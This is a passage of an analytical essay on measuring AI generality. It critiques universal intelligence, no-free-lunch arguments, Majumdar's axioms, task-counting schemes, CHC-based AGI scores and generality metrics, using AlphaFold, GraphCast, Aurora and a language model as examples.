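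Even a small free lunch would refute the claim that general learning is impossible in principle. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that the no-free-lunch theorems would make general intelligence "essentially futile", which contradicts experience. Its counterexample is Solomonoff induction, the idealised prediction method that AIXI builds on, which assumes only that the environment has some unspecified structure. Lattimore and Hutter similarly call the bias towards simplicity universal, in the sense that it favours no class of structured problems over another. If this were entirely true, weighting tasks by simplicity would provide the neutral task distribution that a measure of generality needs, but what counts as simple depends on the reference machine.

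### A reference machine that favours AlphaFold

The usual defence of Kolmogorov complexity is that any two reference machines agree up to a constant, namely the length of the program that lets one simulate the other. This constant matters little for very long objects, but a constant of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, states a result of his that shows how far this can go. Pick any environment *μ* and any small number *ε*. There is a reference machine on which the universal intelligence of every agent *π* satisfies:

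$$\tfrac{1}{2} V_\mu^\pi \;\le\; \Upsilon(\pi) \;<\; \tfrac{1}{2} V_\mu^\pi + \varepsilon$$

In other words, one environment of the evaluator's choosing fixes everybody's score almost exactly.

It isn't hard to construct such a machine for AlphaFold. Take an ordinary reference machine, *U*, and write a program for a folding environment. The program stores a large set of amino acid sequences with their measured structures, shows the agent one sequence at a time and rewards accurate predictions, up to a total of 1. Now build a new machine with that program wired in, which reads its input like this:

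- If the first bit is 1, it runs the folding environment.
- If the first 21 bits are all 0, it runs the rest of the input on *U*.
- Otherwise it loops forever.

The new machine is still universal, because it can run any program for *U* once 21 zeros are added to the front. But the folding environment now has a one-bit program, so its weight is ½. Every other environment's shortest program is 21 bits longer than it was on *U*, so their combined weight is at most 2<sup>−21</sup>, or about one two-millionth.

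An agent that earns 0.9 in the folding environment scores between 0.45 and 0.4500005 on this machine, however it performs in other environments. If AlphaFold (with an adapter) earns 0.9, it outranks every agent that earns less than about 0.899999 from folding, including one that could do every other job in the world. The only agents clearly above it are better protein predictors and programs that have the answers stored. AIXI would still score highest if it used the same machine, as Hibbard notes of AIXI in general, but this is because it would start out almost certain that it was in the folding environment, whose program contains the answers.

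The same method would rank GraphCast or Deep Blue near the top if a different program were built in. It would also rank a program that prints only zeros near the top if the built-in environment rewarded zeros.

A defender of universal intelligence could try to exclude such machines. Hibbard mentions a suggestion from Legg and Hutter to use the universal machine with the fewest states. This rule seems reasonable, and it would exclude the AlphaFold machine, which contains a protein database. But someone must still choose the type of machine in which to count states, and a different choice could make a different universal machine the smallest.

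Another option is to require that every environment have a twin of equal weight in which the rewards are reversed, as Legg and Veness's sampling method does. AlphaFold would then score zero because it ignores rewards. However, someone could add a few lines of code that make AlphaFold return terrible structures whenever its first reward is negative, and it would then do well in both environments.

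The choice of reference machine probably matters little for AlphaFold's classification in the previous section. AlphaFold ranks near the top only if the machine has a protein database, or something close to it, built in, and nobody would choose such a machine by accident. The choice is more worrying when two systems score close together. Whether Claude Fable 5.2 beats a small Q-learning program could depend on which of several ordinary programming languages the evaluator uses to write the environments.

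### The LeCun–Hassabis dispute

In December 2025 the no-free-lunch theorems came up in a public argument about whether humans are generally intelligent. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to humans. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough of the search tree in memory.

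Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He conceded the practical point behind no free lunch, that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the distribution it is learning. But he argued that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, as a Turing machine can, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines. On chess, he thought it more remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all.

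LeCun then co-wrote a longer version of the argument, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). He and his co-authors deny conflating the two ideas. They say that humans have neither universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense nor the ability to adapt to any computable task. They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, which they don't consider obvious, finite memory, time and attention restrict people to "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They want the field to give up generality as a goal and instead measure how fast systems adapt to useful tasks.

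Humans can indeed learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. For example, there are 2<sup>64</sup> possible 8-by-8 black-and-white images, so writing down a typical way of sorting them into two classes takes 2<sup>64</sup> bits, or more than two million terabytes. No person could learn it, and neither could any computer ever built. The typical labelling also has no pattern and no use. If being unable to learn such tasks makes humans specialised, then every physically possible system is specialised, and the word no longer distinguishes a person from Deep Blue.

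Hassabis's Turing-machine criterion is too broad. A cheap laptop is also a Turing machine apart from its limited memory, but most people wouldn't say it's as general as a person. The laptop lacks the right program, and the criterion doesn't measure how good a system is at finding one.

The no-free-lunch theorems don't settle this argument, although Goldfeder and colleagues rely on them twice. They first use the theorems against definitions of artificial general intelligence that cover every computable task, arguing that no algorithm "works best for every problem". This is true, but a system can be broad without being the best at anything. The stronger conclusion, that all methods perform equally well on average, requires uniform weights over tasks, which Wolpert declines to advocate. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't use uniform weights and has a highest-scoring agent, so the theorems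 don't apply to it.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, separately from the theorem, that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the energy for each one approaches zero. This assumes that each task needs its own share, but if tasks have something in common, what a system learns for one can serve many others. They accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they conflict. How often real tasks share structure is an empirical question. Aurora provides some evidence, since one round of pretraining served weather, waves and air pollution.

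They also use the theorem to argue that specialists beat general systems, with AlphaFold as their main example. They expect that an AI that had to fold both proteins and laundry wouldn't match a specialist at proteins, unless it specialised internally by sending different tasks to different parts of itself. This might well be true for a fixed budget, but AlphaFold's record is weak evidence for it. The rivals it beat at CASP were other protein-prediction methods, so its win shows little about how a broad system with the same resources would have done. The exception for internal specialisation also makes the claim hard to test, because a defender of the claim could explain away any broad system that matched AlphaFold by pointing to whichever of its parts handled proteins.

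The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "general". *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about AI, takes a position between the two sides. It accepts that human intelligence isn't universal, but argues that generality comes in degrees and that humans have far more of it than Deep Blue, which couldn't play checkers. It places the Go program AlphaGo in between, because variants of its algorithm also did very well at chess and Atari games. It also acknowledges that there is no mature formal theory of generality and no agreed way to quantify the range of environments.

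Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal has the same gap. It covers only tasks that have "utility", to exclude an infinite number of useless ones. They say they haven't yet defined utility precisely, and that definition would be their task distribution.

### Generality relative to a distribution and a budget

If no neutral distribution exists, one response is to make the distribution part of the definition, as Majumdar (2026) does in *The Relativity of AGI*. In this account, calling an agent *A* generally intelligent is meaningful only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution *μ* over them, a way of scoring performance, and a budget *B* of computing, memory, samples, time and tool calls.

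An agent qualifies if it satisfies nine axioms. The one closest to generality in the everyday sense is breadth, which says that when somebody draws a task *τ* at random from *μ*, the agent's performance Π reaches a threshold *θ* with high probability:

$$P_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

With *δ* = 0.05, for example, the agent must be competent on at least 95% of tasks, weighted by *μ*. The other axioms cover adapting within a task, transferring experience to new tasks, combining skills, coping with small changes, pursuing high-level goals, benefiting from tools, judging its own chances of success and respecting constraints.

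Majumdar then offers a series of theorems about this definition. They vary a lot in quality.

Majumdar's central no-free-lunch theorem is that an agent can qualify as general under one task distribution *μ* and fail under another. His proof puts all the weight on a task the agent does well, then all of it on a task the agent does badly. This works for the breadth axiom but not for all nine axioms, because the transfer and tool-use axioms require improvement over a baseline, which doing well on one task doesn't guarantee. Still, the breadth verdict depends so heavily on *μ* that AlphaFold satisfies the axiom if *μ* contains only protein structures. Majumdar says that the axiom rules out competence in a single domain, but it does so only if *μ* covers several.

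He also claims that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can make an agent fail, but the proof covers only changes larger than *δ*. If an agent never fails under *μ* and *δ* is 0.05, it still passes after 3% of the weight moves onto tasks it can't do, because it remains competent on the other 97%. The claim is true only for agents whose failure rate is already at the limit *δ*.

Another theorem is that an agent's lowest average score over all possible task distributions equals its score on its worst task. This is almost trivial, because the worst distribution puts all its weight on that task.

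Majumdar's theorem about transfer applies a known bound from learning theory to agents that practise on sampled tasks. It limits the expected gap between an agent's score on the practice tasks and its score on new ones, and the limit shrinks as the agent absorbs less information from the practice tasks. Majumdar concludes that when the agent absorbs little, its practice results are a poor guide to its performance on new tasks, but the bound implies the opposite. The bound also doesn't limit how much an agent can transfer.

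Two further proofs contain errors. According to his theorem on robustness, any positive probability of a large drop in performance violates the axiom, but the axiom explicitly allows such drops with probability up to *δ*. He also argues that no finite set of test results can settle whether an agent qualifies under an unknown distribution. His proof uses two distributions that an evaluator supposedly can't tell apart. A task that the agent fails never appears in one of them, and appears with some probability greater than *δ* in the other. But if *δ* is 0.05 and that probability is 6%, a sample of 100 tasks from the second distribution would include the failed task 99.8% of the time, which would distinguish it from the first. A similar result might be provable with more carefully chosen distributions.

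Majumdar's most dramatic claim is that no computable procedure can decide whether an agent qualifies, so no AI system could certify its own generality. The claim relies on Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide any non-trivial question about the behaviour of arbitrary programs. That difficulty comes from programs that might run forever, but Majumdar's agents must stay within a budget. With a finite list of finite tasks, an evaluator could therefore, in principle, decide whether an agent qualifies by running it on every task and adding up the results, though this might take far too much computation to be practical.

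Majumdar's definition is therefore more useful than most of his theorems, because anyone who uses it to claim that a system is general must state most of the choices that any measure of generality requires.

### Verdict on the four systems

When all possible problems are weighted equally, AlphaFold, GraphCast, Aurora and Claude Fable 5.2 score the same as a random guesser, so equal weighting can't classify them. Weighting problems by their simplicity on an ordinary reference machine gives the classifications in the previous section, while using the AlphaFold machine instead ranks AlphaFold near the top.

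Majumdar's breadth axiom gives a different answer for each distribution. The table shows roughly what the answers would be if the threshold were performance good enough for professional use and *δ* were 0.05. Here Aurora includes its fine-tuned versions, and Fable 5.2 is not allowed to run other models.

| Task distribution | AlphaFold | GraphCast | Aurora | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only protein structures | Pass | Fail | Fail | Probably fail |
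| Only ten-day global weather | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Weather, waves and air pollution equally | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Only written office tasks | Fail | Fail | Fail | Possibly pass |
| All of the above equally | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only the third row shows that Aurora is broader than GraphCast, because someone chose a distribution that includes the additional tasks Aurora handles. All four systems fail the test in the last row, although Fable 5.2 is plainly the broadest of them, because a pass-or-fail test with a high threshold doesn't record degrees of breadth.

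The full set of nine axioms is stricter, and some systems fail it under every task distribution. GraphCast and Aurora do, because they can't call tools and so can't satisfy the tool-use axiom. AlphaFold is arguable, because its input includes related sequences found by searching a database, and an evaluator could count that search as a tool. Fable 5.2 can use tools and might pass under a suitable distribution. Oddly, a system that did every task perfectly without tools would fail, because the axiom requires tools to improve the agent's average score by a set amount.

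## Counting tasks, and what counts as one task

Majumdar's breadth axiom records only a pass or a fail, so it gives AlphaFold and Claude Fable 5.2 the same result on a mixed list of tasks. Reporting the share of tasks a system passes keeps more of the information. Coverage is the share of a stated list of tasks that a system performs above a stated threshold:

$$C(A) = \sum_i w_i \, [\, s_i(A) \ge \theta_i \,]$$

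The square bracket equals 1 if system *A*'s score on task *i* reaches the threshold *θ<sub>i</sub>*, and 0 otherwise. The weights *w<sub>i</sub>* add up to 1, and choosing them means choosing a task distribution. With equal weights, coverage is the fraction of listed tasks that *A* passes.

The threshold fixes the worst fault of the simple average, which gives AlphaFold the same score as a weak system that scores 0.1 on all ten tasks. With a threshold of 0.5, AlphaFold covers 10% of the list and the weak system covers none. Better protein predictions don't raise AlphaFold's coverage, because it already passes the protein task.

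Coverage depends heavily on the threshold, though. Suppose a language model is tested on ten tasks and outperforms 95% of people on three, 60% on five and 30% on two. Its coverage is 80% if it has to beat the median person, 30% if it has to beat nine people in ten, and zero if it has to beat everyone.

### Columns, levels and requests

The best-known scheme of this kind is the Levels of AGI framework, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote its definition of generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". The framework is a grid whose rows are performance levels, based on the share of people a system outperforms. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives these shares as over 50% for "competent", over 90% for "expert",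 over 99% for "virtuoso" and 100% for "superhuman". The columns separate narrow systems, which handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid with AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish in the superhuman narrow cell.

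The grid's main merit is that it rates skill and breadth separately. Accounts of the grid disagree about AlphaGo's skill, but both treat the program as narrow. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* rates it superhuman, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report it one row lower, as virtuoso.

Comparing AI systems with people makes more sense for Go than for protein structure prediction. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows Morris and colleagues in calling AlphaFold superhuman, on the grounds that it predicts structures more accurately than the most capable scientists. But scientists don't predict structures unaided, so this standard is easy to meet, and much older software would probably meet it too.

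Aurora is harder to place than AlphaFold. It forecasts weather, ocean waves, air pollution and cyclone tracks, and it would be narrow if these counted as one clearly scoped set of tasks. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* adds a middle column called "Broad", for diverse and complex tasks across multiple domains. Aurora would belong there if weather and waves counted as different domains, but the grid doesn't include a rule for deciding whether they do.

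Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use five levels above zero to get finer gradations. An agent at G.1 masters one task, such as a single game, and can't transfer its ability even to closely related domains. An agent at G.2 masters a set of closely related tasks with a common structure, such as board games. An agent at G.3 works across domains that need different cognitive capabilities, one at G.4 works across most human cognitive domains, and one at G.5 works across all of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at G.3. The levels are still coarse, since the last two systems share one even though tools let Claude do things that ChatGPT-3.5 can't.

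The grid and the five levels don't include a list of tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define generality as operating effectively across different roles, contexts, cognitive tasks or economically valuable tasks. An evaluator would get a different count from each of these four units.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues regard a system as general if outside users can ask it to perform many tasks, and they suggest the functions in its programming interface as a rough list of those tasks. Internal tasks don't count, so a large firm that delivers one service is specialised even though it also does its own accounting and hiring. They concede that some functions are broader than others and that the definition isn't fully rigorous. The definition also oddly classifies a language model of any size as specialised if users can reach it only through a next-token function, but an office suite with hundreds of menu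 commands as general.

### One forecast or 1,380

All of these schemes require someone to decide where one task ends and the next begins. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast beat HRES on about 90% of 1,380 targets, each a combination of a weather variable, a height and a lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). Depending on where the lines are drawn, GraphCast could count as doing one task, weather forecasting, or 1,380.

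If a list contains nine language tasks and weather forecasting, a language model that passes only the language tasks covers 90% of the list, and GraphCast, which passes only forecasting, covers 10%. If each of the 1,380 forecasting targets counts as a separate task, the list has 1,389 entries. GraphCast then passes about 1,242 of them, and the language model still passes nine.

| How the evaluator counts forecasting | GraphCast | Language model |
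|---|---|---|
| One task out of ten | 10% | 90% |
| 1,380 tasks out of 1,389 | 89% | 0.6% |
| 1,380 targets that share a tenth of the weight | 9% | 90% |
| 1,380 targets that share half of the weight | 45% | 50% |

Both systems are the same in every row. Far fewer than 1,380 targets are enough to change the result. At a 90% pass rate, GraphCast ties with the language model once the evaluator splits forecasting into ten tasks.

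The obvious objection to counting these as 1,380 tasks is that the targets overlap, which makes the count look inflated. Temperature at one height is a good guide to temperature slightly higher up, and a forecast for five days ahead is similar to one for five and a half. GraphCast also produces all its variables together, from one network.

I think the objection is correct, but it also applies to language. Summarising a news story overlaps with summarising a legal judgment, and language benchmarks often list such tasks separately. If evaluators merged every pair of overlapping tasks on both sides, the nine language tasks might shrink to three or four.

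Grouping the tasks first, as in the last two rows of the table, reduces the problem, because splitting forecasting into more targets changes almost nothing if its share of the weight is fixed. But the evaluator still has to decide how many groups there are. In the third row, each language task is its own group. In the fourth, language is one group and weather is another, which nearly closes the gap.

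### One action under several descriptions

An evaluator can also do the reverse and merge a language model's tasks into one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation", or predicting the next token after a text and a request to translate it. Under the last description, everything a language model does is one task.

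That description would also fit GraphCast, which builds a forecast one snapshot at a time, as a language model builds a text one token at a time. If the task is "predict the next item in a sequence", both systems do the same task on different data.

Philosophers of action have long disagreed about how to count actions. Donald Davidson's 1963 essay *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* describes a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson thinks the man does one thing, which has four descriptions. Alvin Goldman's *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) counts four acts, because each has a different property. If a language model produces a French sentence, an evaluator who follows Davidson would count one action, whether it is described as translation or next-token prediction, while one who follows Goldman would count at least two.

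Settling that dispute wouldn't settle questions about coverage, because coverage is about abilities, and an ability has to be general over many occasions. A closer match is a problem for reliabilism, the view in the theory of knowledge that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) points out that any single process belongs to many types. Someone who sees a maple tree through a window is using vision, identifying a tree, and looking through glass on a sunny afternoon. These types differ in reliability, so the theory needs a principled way to choose one. Conee and Feldman considered several proposals and thought none worked.

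A single accurate GraphCast forecast is an instance of "weather forecasting", "forecasting temperature five days ahead" and "predicting the next item in a sequence". GraphCast's reliability and coverage differ across these three tasks.

Whether two systems share an ability also depends on whether one compares results or mechanisms. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, trace this back to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, whatever it consists of. They object that two systems can perform the same function by entirely different means, so they don't infer a shared cognitive ability from matching outputs. For example, HRES and GraphCast both forecast the weather, but HRES solves physical equations while GraphCast applies patterns learned from past weather. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring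 Progress Toward AGI*, deliberately take the opposite approach and look at what a system accomplishes, however it does so.

Measures of coverage have to follow Burnell and colleagues on this, at least for counting. If each mechanism counted as one ability, every system made of a single trained network would have exactly one ability, and AlphaFold and Claude Fable 5.2 would have the same coverage.

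### Human abilities as a ready-made list

Some defenders of reliabilism reply that psychology can identify the right types of process. Several recent measures of AI similarly take their list from research on human intelligence. The usual choice is Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory (CHC), which researchers derived from over a century of data showing which test scores rise and fall together across people. It has a general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow ones at the base.

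*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term AGI for a system that can handle at least as wide a range of mental work as a well-educated adult, and do it at least as well. It uses CHC to make that standard testable, measuring ten abilities that are each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage because they couldn't keep learning from experience.

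Equal weights at the top level prevent the padding that helped GraphCast, since a hundred extra arithmetic problems would leave mathematics at 10%. Each 10% still has to be divided among narrow abilities, and the results can look strange. All of natural science is worth 2%, while skill with a mouse pointer, which the example test measures by how many circles a system draws in 20 seconds, is worth 1%.

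The ten headings are also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues split memory into three headings, which makes it 30% of the total. Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, but they count memory as one and include attention, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition. Merging the three kinds of memory in the CHC list, which would leave eight equally weighted headings, would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 65% and GPT-4's from 27% to about 29%.

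Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights one of many possible configurations and recommend publishing the whole profile, because a total can hide a crippling weakness. Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school and report, for each faculty, the percentage of people it outperforms. They don't propose a single total.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) keeps a total but varies the exponent used to combine the scores, which can control how much one low score reduces the total. For GPT-5's ten scores, an ordinary average gives 57%, while averaging their square roots and squaring the result gives 49%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, gives zero because GPT-5 scores zero on long-term memory storage.

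One advantage of CHC over an improvised list is that nobody designed it to make an AI system look good or bad. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits CHC for this independent origin. It adds that evaluators use discretion when they adapt the tests to machines, weight them and decide what counts as a pass, and that they should disclose these choices.

Those choices show up clearly in a simpler CHC score. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models*, rate a system 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five domains. Four are cognitive (quantitative knowledge, fluid reasoning, visual processing and language) and the fifth covers the senses and movement. The score is:

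$$G = 0.5 \times (\text{average of the four cognitive domains}) + 0.5 \times (\text{sensory and motor domain})$$

Donvito and Lieto give half the total weight to the fifth domain, sensing and moving, which they justify with research that treats thought as rooted in perception and action. Language models get full marks in the four cognitive domains and zero in the fifth, so they score 0.5. With equal weights they would score 0.8. A robot with full marks for sensing and moving and zero for everything else would also score 0.5, or 0.2 with equal weights.

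A three-step scale also needs a threshold for "covers", and this one seems lenient. Donvito and Lieto report that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both from 2023, solved fewer than 4 of 40 abstract grid puzzles, while the median person solved 15. They still give language models full marks for fluid reasoning, partly because of good results on analogies.

Later work applies the formula to Centaur, a model with a specialised purpose. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, on over ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments so that it would predict what people do. Da Pelo and colleagues give it full marks for quantitative knowledge, reasoning and language, and zero for the other two domains. Its score is 0.375, three-quarters of what a language model with vision gets. Centaur keeps most of its breadth because it started as a broad model, so a system built for a narrow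 purpose can still be broad.

These lists are much worse at describing AlphaFold. One sample science question from Hendrycks and colleagues is about the molecular geometry of sulphur tetrafluoride. AlphaFold predicts the geometry of far larger molecules, but it would get no credit here because it can't read the question and the molecule isn't a protein. Its overall score would be 0%. A pocket calculator operated by a person could score 1%, for quick arithmetic.

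Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised know-how because they want to measure human-level cognition, not economic value. That is reasonable for defining a human-like AGI, but as a measure of generality it misses abilities that people lack. A system that predicted protein structures, weather, earthquakes and a thousand other things no person can predict would still score zero if it did nothing that people do. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems are likely to have cognitive processes that humans lack, but their ten faculties don't include any.

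### Other rules for telling tasks apart

The boundary between tasks also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act describes general-purpose models as able to perform a "wide range of distinct tasks". Several other rules could determine which tasks are distinct, but none gives sensible answers for all four systems.

The easiest rule to apply is that two problems belong to the same task if they take the same kind of input and need the same kind of output. AlphaFold turns sequences into coordinates, which is one task, and GraphCast turns grids into grids, which is another. Aurora uses different sets of variables for weather, waves and air pollution, so it has several tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 turns text and images into text, so it has one task, or two if images count separately. Aurora is therefore more general than Fable 5.2 under this rule, and a system could gain tasks just by accepting a new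 file format.

Counting use cases has the opposite fault, because it makes a system look broad when people find many uses for a single kind of output. People could use one GraphCast forecast to route ships, plan harvests, trade electricity or evacuate a coast, and AlphaFold's structures could serve drug design and basic biology. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that basic tools such as encryption would then count as more general-purpose than the applications that rely on them. They also discuss a version that weights use cases by money, based on a leaked document from OpenAI and Microsoft that tied AGI to earnings. They say this version would make BlackRock's investment software Aladdin far more general than a language model.

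Occupations are a better unit for office work. A system that can do parts of the jobs of a lawyer, a programmer and a translator is broader than one that can do part of only one job. Counting occupations classifies both AlphaFold, which does part of a structural biologist's work, and Fable 5.2 as expected. But a job combines many tasks, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite labour research showing that workers always do more than their prescribed tasks. Occupations also change over time. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did arithmetic, so a calculator would once have covered an entire occupation.

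Instead of counting jobs, an evaluator could measure the size of each task by how long it would take a person. El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention a related idea from the study of collaborative projects, where granularity means the time and energy a piece of work takes. But a person could not produce a GraphCast forecast by hand before the weather arrived, so the task would have either no defined size or an enormous one.

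A rule based on description length makes no reference to people. It counts two tasks as distinct if a program that sets and scores one is little help in writing a short program for the other. The rule handles GraphCast's 1,380 targets well. Given a program that scores all of them, specifying one takes at most 11 bits, because 2<sup>11</sup> is 2,048. If tasks must differ by, say, 100 bits to count as distinct, all the targets count as one task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the same idea differently, suggesting the length of the shortest description as one way to measure how complex a goal is.

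Unfortunately, the same cutoff also merges tasks that should be counted separately. A program that sets addition problems needs only a tiny change to set multiplication problems, yet a child who can add can't necessarily multiply. Chess and a version of chess in which the aim is to lose also differ by only a few bits, and a strong player of one could be hopeless at the other.

AlphaFold causes a different difficulty. The number of tasks it covers depends on whether the shortest program for scoring its predictions stores measured structures or simulates physics, and nobody can compute which. If the program stores structures, each new family of proteins needs many more bits, and AlphaFold covers thousands of tasks. If it simulates physics, all proteins are one task. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that people also perform some tasks without being able to state the rules they follow. An evaluator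 would struggle to write any description of those tasks.

The most natural rule is probably transfer, which counts two problems as the same task if competence at one brings competence at the other. Under this rule, addition and multiplication are separate tasks, as they should be, and forecasting temperature at neighbouring heights is one task. Whether wave forecasting is a separate task from weather forecasting depends on how much extra training the rule allows, because the pretrained Aurora model can forecast waves only after fine-tuning.

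Transfer doesn't divide tasks into neat groups, however. It can run in only one direction, since a surgeon can probably dress a wound but knowing how to dress a wound isn't enough to operate. It can also weaken over a series of small steps. A system that can forecast the weather at one lead time can usually forecast it 12 hours further ahead, and 20 such steps reach ten days, but many systems that can forecast tomorrow's weather are useless at ten days. An evaluator therefore has to draw a line somewhere in the series, and any line separates two tasks that count as one under the rule.

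If two tasks count as one when learning the first transfers to the second, the count depends on which learner is used. Using the system under test doesn't work, because a system that learned every task as soon as it learned any would have only one task, and the most general learner possible would look as narrow as AlphaFold. The evaluator therefore needs a fixed reference group, such as people. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model already comes close to this, since its broad abilities are clusters of skills that tend to go together in the human population, but its list of abilities has no place for protein folding.

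### Verdict on the four systems

The levels and columns put the four systems in a plausible order, mostly because the people applying them already have an intuition about which tasks are alike. AlphaFold is narrow and probably at Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's G.1. GraphCast is also narrow, at G.1 or G.2 depending on whether its variables count as separate tasks. Aurora with its fine-tuned versions is at G.2, and Fable 5.2 is at least at G.3.

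The table gives rough counts for each rule. Aurora again includes its fine-tuned versions, and Fable 5.2 can't run other models.

| What makes one task | AlphaFold | GraphCast | Aurora | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output type | 1 | 1 | Several | 1 or 2 |
| Use case | Many | Many | Many | Very many |
| Function that users can call | 1 | 1 | Several | 1 |
| Human occupation | Part of 1 | Part of 1 | Parts of 1 to 3 | Parts of many |
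| Human cognitive ability | 0 | 0 | 0 | Most of the 10, some only in part |
| Description length | 1 or thousands | 1 | 1 or several | Many |
| Transfer, with people as the reference | 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | Many |

AlphaFold and GraphCast are classified as narrow and Fable 5.2 as broad whether tasks are counted by occupation, by cognitive ability or by how skills transfer in people. All three methods base their units on human beings. They are weaker at distinguishing Aurora from GraphCast. Both score zero on the list of cognitive abilities, and the other two methods separate them only if forecasting waves or air pollution is a different profession or skill from forecasting weather.

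Finding Fable 5.2's exact score on the list from Hendrycks and colleagues would take a full evaluation. The score can't exceed 90%, because hearing is worth a tenth of the total and Fable 5.2 doesn't take in or produce sound.

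## Generality as even performance up to a level of difficulty

Coverage ignores how hard the tasks are. A system that passes the five easiest of ten tasks has the same coverage as one that passes five scattered at random, although the first may simply have reached the limit of its ability. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, illustrate the difference with calculators. Nobody would call a calculator general if it could multiply only even numbers. An ordinary pocket calculator fails on every number too long for it, yet people still consider it general for multiplication.

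On this view, a general system solves all kinds of problem up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) defines two measures based on this idea. Capability measures the difficulty of the problems a system solves, and generality measures how evenly it solves them.

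### From a curve to two numbers

The evaluator starts with a set of problems, each with a difficulty *h* of zero or more. For every level of difficulty, the evaluator works out the share of problems the system solves, *ψ*(*h*), and plots it as a curve. Capability is the area under the curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\, dh$$

A system that solves everything up to difficulty 7 and nothing beyond has a capability of 7. Unlike an average score, capability doesn't rise when the evaluator adds easy problems, because every level of difficulty counts equally however many problems it contains.

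The next step is the average difficulty of the problems the system solves, again counting each level equally:

$$\mathbb{H} = \frac{1}{\Psi}\int_0^\infty h\, \psi(h)\, dh$$

For the system that solves everything up to 7, this is 3.5, exactly half its capability. Any other curve with the same area has some of its successes further to the right, so its average is higher. Spread measures the excess, and generality is its reciprocal:

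$$S = \sqrt{\Psi\,(2\mathbb{H} - \Psi)} \qquad\qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

The square root puts spread in the same units as difficulty. If a system's chance of success falls with difficulty, following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on its ability, spread equals that distribution's standard deviation. Spread is then roughly the range of difficulty between problems the system reliably solves and problems it reliably fails.

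The table compares three systems that all have a capability of 1.

| System | Average difficulty solved | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every problem up to difficulty 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves half of all problems up to difficulty 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Solves everything in one domain of ten, up to difficulty 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.33 |

The specialist in the last row solves a tenth of the problems at each level up to 10, so its area is 10 × 0.1 = 1. The average difficulty of its solved problems is 5, which gives a spread of √(1 × (10 − 1)) = 3. Unlike the simple average, the formula separates narrow systems from broad ones of equal capability.

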